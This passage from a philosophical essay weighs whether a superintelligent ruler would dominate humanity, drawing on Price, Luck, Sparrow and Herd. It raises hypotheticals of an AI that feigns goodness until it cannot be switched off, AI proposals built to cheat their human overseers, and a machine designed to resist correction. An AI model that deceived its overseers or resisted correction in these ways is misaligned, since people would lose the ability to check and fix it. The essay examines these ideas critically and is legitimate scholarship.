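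Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though humanity has a master in it. He concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much as they can have while leaving room for something to interfere when interference is right.

It is hard to disagree about which future is better. But the victims in the first story are other civilisations, and Price never thought that liberty included a right to attack one's neighbours. He would have asked who does the restraining, and he would probably have wanted a version of his European senate for Luck's galaxy, with the threatened civilisations represented.

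Luck also says that if only uncontrolled interference can stop terrorists or a rogue nation from committing an atrocity, somebody should dominate them. In most real cases, police who answer to courts and voters can stop them. On Pettit's account, this interference is not domination, because citizens share control of it. A master becomes necessary only when no accountable power is strong enough, and Luck ensures that none is by telling a story in which the whole human race is corrupted at once.

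Still, the story should have troubled Price more than most people. He claimed that a people will never oppress itself, but it may still oppress outsiders, and he agreed with Hume that free states treat their provinces worst of all. A colonist in 1774 might have been very glad of a power that could stop Parliament from closing the port of Boston, even if he had no control over that power. Luck makes a good case that people should sometimes welcome a power they cannot control, but the case is for a power to prevent atrocities, and a superintelligence could also interfere in everything else.

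Luck grants that the machine in the second story dominates people, and he does not refute the claim that they would be unfree. He instead rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, if that means completely free. He ends by saying that he would hopefully not begrudge the machine's existence "despite the loss of freedom that might result". Both Price and Luck defend the perfect ruler, but Price thinks that its subjects lose no freedom, while Luck thinks that they lose some and may be right to accept the loss.

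Luck goes further and says that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of agent, anything bad about it would not come from the loss of freedom. His stories don't support that. A man may be right to let a surgeon amputate his leg to save his life, but losing the leg is still bad for him.

### A ruler that will not do harm and one that cannot

Sparrow counts as a master any machine that could harm people if it wanted to. That covers a machine that is kind today but whose aims might change, and also a kind machine that will never want to change its aims. Sparrow does not count a machine whose design prevents it from even forming a wish to harm people.

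The second and third machines differ only slightly. Both have the means to destroy humanity, and neither will ever use them. The third machine can't want to kill everyone, but it too could do so if it wanted to. If that conditional power makes the second machine a master, Sparrow needs to explain why it doesn't make the third one a master as well.

Luck has a good answer to Sparrow's doubt that a machine with such limits would be a real agent. Most people could not bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less able to decide things for themselves. So the third machine could have a will of its own, and people could be subject to that will.

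A ruler that cannot wish to do harm can still overrule people for their own good. It might forbid smoking or mountaineering, or stop a marriage it foresaw would end badly. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit calls this paternalism and counts it as a clear example of domination, because the person who interferes acts on his own view of someone else's interests and treats that person's view as inferior.

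To avoid dominating anyone, the machine would have to be unable to override people's decisions. Being unable to wish them harm would not be enough. But then it could not stop them from doing something terrible, like the attacks on other civilisations in Luck's first future. This is the real difficulty in his paper, because a machine that could overrule people to prevent such acts would be humanity's master. People could soften the dilemma by agreeing in advance on a few things the machine must always prevent. They would then live under limits they had chosen, though their grandchildren would not have chosen them.

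### Who would judge the ruler

Luck's machine interferes only when it is right to. In his example, it would not stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, because that would not be worth the loss of the parent's freedom, but it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. Some cases will be borderline, but Luck expects a superintelligence to see where the line falls far more clearly than people do.

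That helps with borderline cases that are hard because people lack information, but many are hard for other reasons. Parents who raise a child in a strict religion may agree on every fact with neighbours who think the upbringing is ruining the child's life. The machine would presumably have an opinion, and it might be the correct one, but parents who thought it was wrong would have nobody to appeal to. Price had asked who was to judge whether Britain governed equitably, and under Luck's machine, as under Parliament, the ruler would be the judge.

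Luck draws some support from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have power over their children that the children do not control. Taking it away would deprive children of good care and the closeness of family life, so she asks only for the least dominating arrangement that preserves these things. Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. It does show that, but children grow up, and in the meantime a court can take them away from an abusive parent. Neither would be true of people under a superintelligence.

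People would also need a way to know that the ruler was good. Good laws wouldn't prove it, because a bad machine that was waiting until nobody could switch it off would make them too. Price told the defenders of kings that if God had appointed some people to command the rest, he would have given them a visible sign. Price thought wisdom and goodness were not such a sign, because they "love the shade" and mostly belong to people who stay out of public life.

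*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that two AIs might be able to supervise the making of a third that both could trust, but that humans are unlikely to be skilled enough to propose a trustworthy design themselves or to tell honest proposals from ones that would cheat them. Engineers could test a machine before giving it power, and would probably catch some bad ones. But good conduct without power is limited evidence of how someone will behave with it, as Price's early peoples found out with their heroes.

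Theologians can avoid this problem by arguing, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne does, that God's goodness follows from his other properties. On the account of Swinburne, whose conception of God Luck borrows, a being that knows everything knows which action is best, and a being free from irrational influences will do what it believes is best. This argument doesn't show that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good, because a machine gets its aims from the people who build it. Sparrow mentions an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a machine built to make paperclips, and extremely good at making them, uses human beings as raw material.

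Price's reasoning about God implies that if the machine were incapable of doing harm, its subjects would be completely free, because it could not oppress them. But if nobody could tell that it was harmless, they might still live in the dread that Gordon and Priestley described. People who trusted a clever impostor would feel completely free even though they were not. Price spoke of men on whom "we might absolutely depend", and nobody can sensibly depend on a ruler without some grounds. Until people have those grounds, his exception gives them no reason to hand over power, especially power they could never take back.

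### Laws for a ruler that always does right

If a ruler's goodness were certain, laws that restrained it might do more harm than good. A reader makes this argument in a comment on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay posted on the internet forum LessWrong (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The essay claims that whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat the army and ignore Congress, so that liberal democracy would survive only by that person's grace. Another reader had suggested that the rule of law and protected rights would still make sense under a superintelligence, even if democracy did not. The comment disputes this as follows:

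1. People bind governments with fixed rules mostly because they don't fully trust them, and partly because they want to know what to expect.
2. Every fixed rule goes wrong in some cases where everyone would prefer an exception.
3. A benevolent superintelligence would deserve full trust, so it could simply do what was best in each case.
4. It could also make life predictable by telling anyone who asked whether a particular act would get them into trouble.
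5. Some rights exist only to avoid a slippery slope. Most Americans protect hateful speech because they fear where the government would stop if it began banning things, but a superintelligence could draw the line in the right place.

A University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), made a similar case. According to its abstract, law is valuable because people remember little, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limitations have less reason to value it.

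This is partly right. A speed limit that delays a doctor on an empty road at night is a bad rule for that road at that moment, but people put up with it because they would not trust every driver to decide for himself. But the fourth step gives people less than the law does. *The Rule of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the basic demand that people in authority exercise power within established public norms and not at their own discretion. A Roman slave who asked his master in the morning whether he might open the shop could get an honest answer and know what to expect, but he couldn't hold his master to that answer in the afternoon.

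The commenter could reply that nobody needs to hold a ruler to its word if it never makes a mistake. But the speech example is poor, because people disagree about where the limits should be, not just about who can be trusted to set them. And if they cannot verify that the ruler is good, they still have the most common reason for wanting laws.

Whether laws could hold such a ruler is another matter. If Anyone Builds It imagines a city whose law gives mice all the big decisions and requires the human residents to obey them. The mice would have no way to enforce this. The essay on liberal democracy therefore considers building the restraint into the machine, so that it protects people's liberties and refuses any order to violate them. It also gives several reasons for doubt:

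- A small group would still control the machine's training, though the law might require them to do it in public and submit to audits.
- An instruction that nobody could change would probably misfire, as the laws of robotics do in Isaac Asimov's stories.
- The machine would have to resist correction in order to protect democracy, so its designers could not repair their own mistakes.
- People might one day think of something better than liberal democracy and be unable to adopt it.

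Priestley would have cared most about the last, because he objected to any plan that left no room for experiment. The second and third show that the commenter's complaint about fixed rules applies just as much to a machine with fixed aims, which will also sometimes do the wrong thing if its makers cannot foresee every case.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democratic government are the best way to deal even with transformative AI and the settlement of space, and that pessimists underestimate how often liberal societies have got past predicted crises. But the rulers of those societies needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and a superintelligence might not need them.

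### Whether secure power would make its holder better

If a person controlled the superintelligence, Price's fear about human rulers would seem to apply in full. Seth Herd thinks the opposite may be true. He debates the question with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* and argues his side at greater length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*.

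Herd argues that the fight to win and keep power is what has corrupted rulers. Most kings knew that if they fell, their enemies might torture and kill them and their families. They needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers lied to them. Someone who controlled an obedient superintelligence and had no rivals would be safe. He could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself and get honest advice. Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, so he expects such a ruler to improve over decades or centuries. He writes that secure power "probably purifies". He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the risk of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent.

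Price said that the constant experience of the world proved him right about power. Herd has a fair reply, which is that every ruler in that experience could lose his throne, and all of them grew old and died. But if those limits keep history from refuting Herd, they also keep it from giving him much support. One of his examples is Russian serfdom, where he says some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing financial ruin, though he admits that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models. He also cites a Soviet party chief who promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years, and later killed himself. This example shows that dictators can do great harm through bad information, but not whether they would be kind if they had good information.

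The best evidence on the other side is cousin_it's example of Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese. Since he was the same man with the same enemies in both cases, cousin_it concludes that his treatment of people depended mostly on how much power he had over them. Herd answers that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to rob anyone. Both explanations fit the facts, but Leopold was already a king when he robbed the Congo, and it is not obvious that a man like him would stop wanting more once he had enough.

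Another reader called Herd's essay wishful thinking, arguing that ordinary bad people hurt others whenever it brings them the slightest pleasure or profit, and that a rich ruler could still enjoy small pleasures at other people's expense. Herd replied that most people have more empathy than cruelty in them, which should be enough once kindness requires no sacrifice. Someone else asked him to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for but whose mind matures only if he requests it, which he might never think to do.

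Much depends on whether the ruler's AI adviser would be honest. In the debate, cousin_it argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI. Herd thinks the ruler would have to order the AI to flatter him and would remember giving the order. But he concedes in a note that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this would tempt a ruler to give the order.

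Even if Herd is right, people could not absolutely depend on his ruler. The ruler would get power first and improve afterwards, and Herd jokes that people might have to celebrate a weekly "Samday" in the ruler's honour for a decade or a millennium. He offers such rule only as the lesser evil, because he thinks that if everyone had an AI that could invent weapons, somebody would sooner or later build a weapon that nobody could stop. His opponent expects defences to keep up, and points out that spreading power has usually helped the people it affects, as when India's great famines ended when British rule did. Both would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence.

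One commenter objected that even a perfectly safe ruler would worry about what people thought of him, and so would try to control their ideas. Herd replied that the easiest way to win people's approval is to give them what they want. But he added that the ruler could have the machine make everyone think highly of him, and that this "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". People under that ruler would sincerely call him good whether or not he was.
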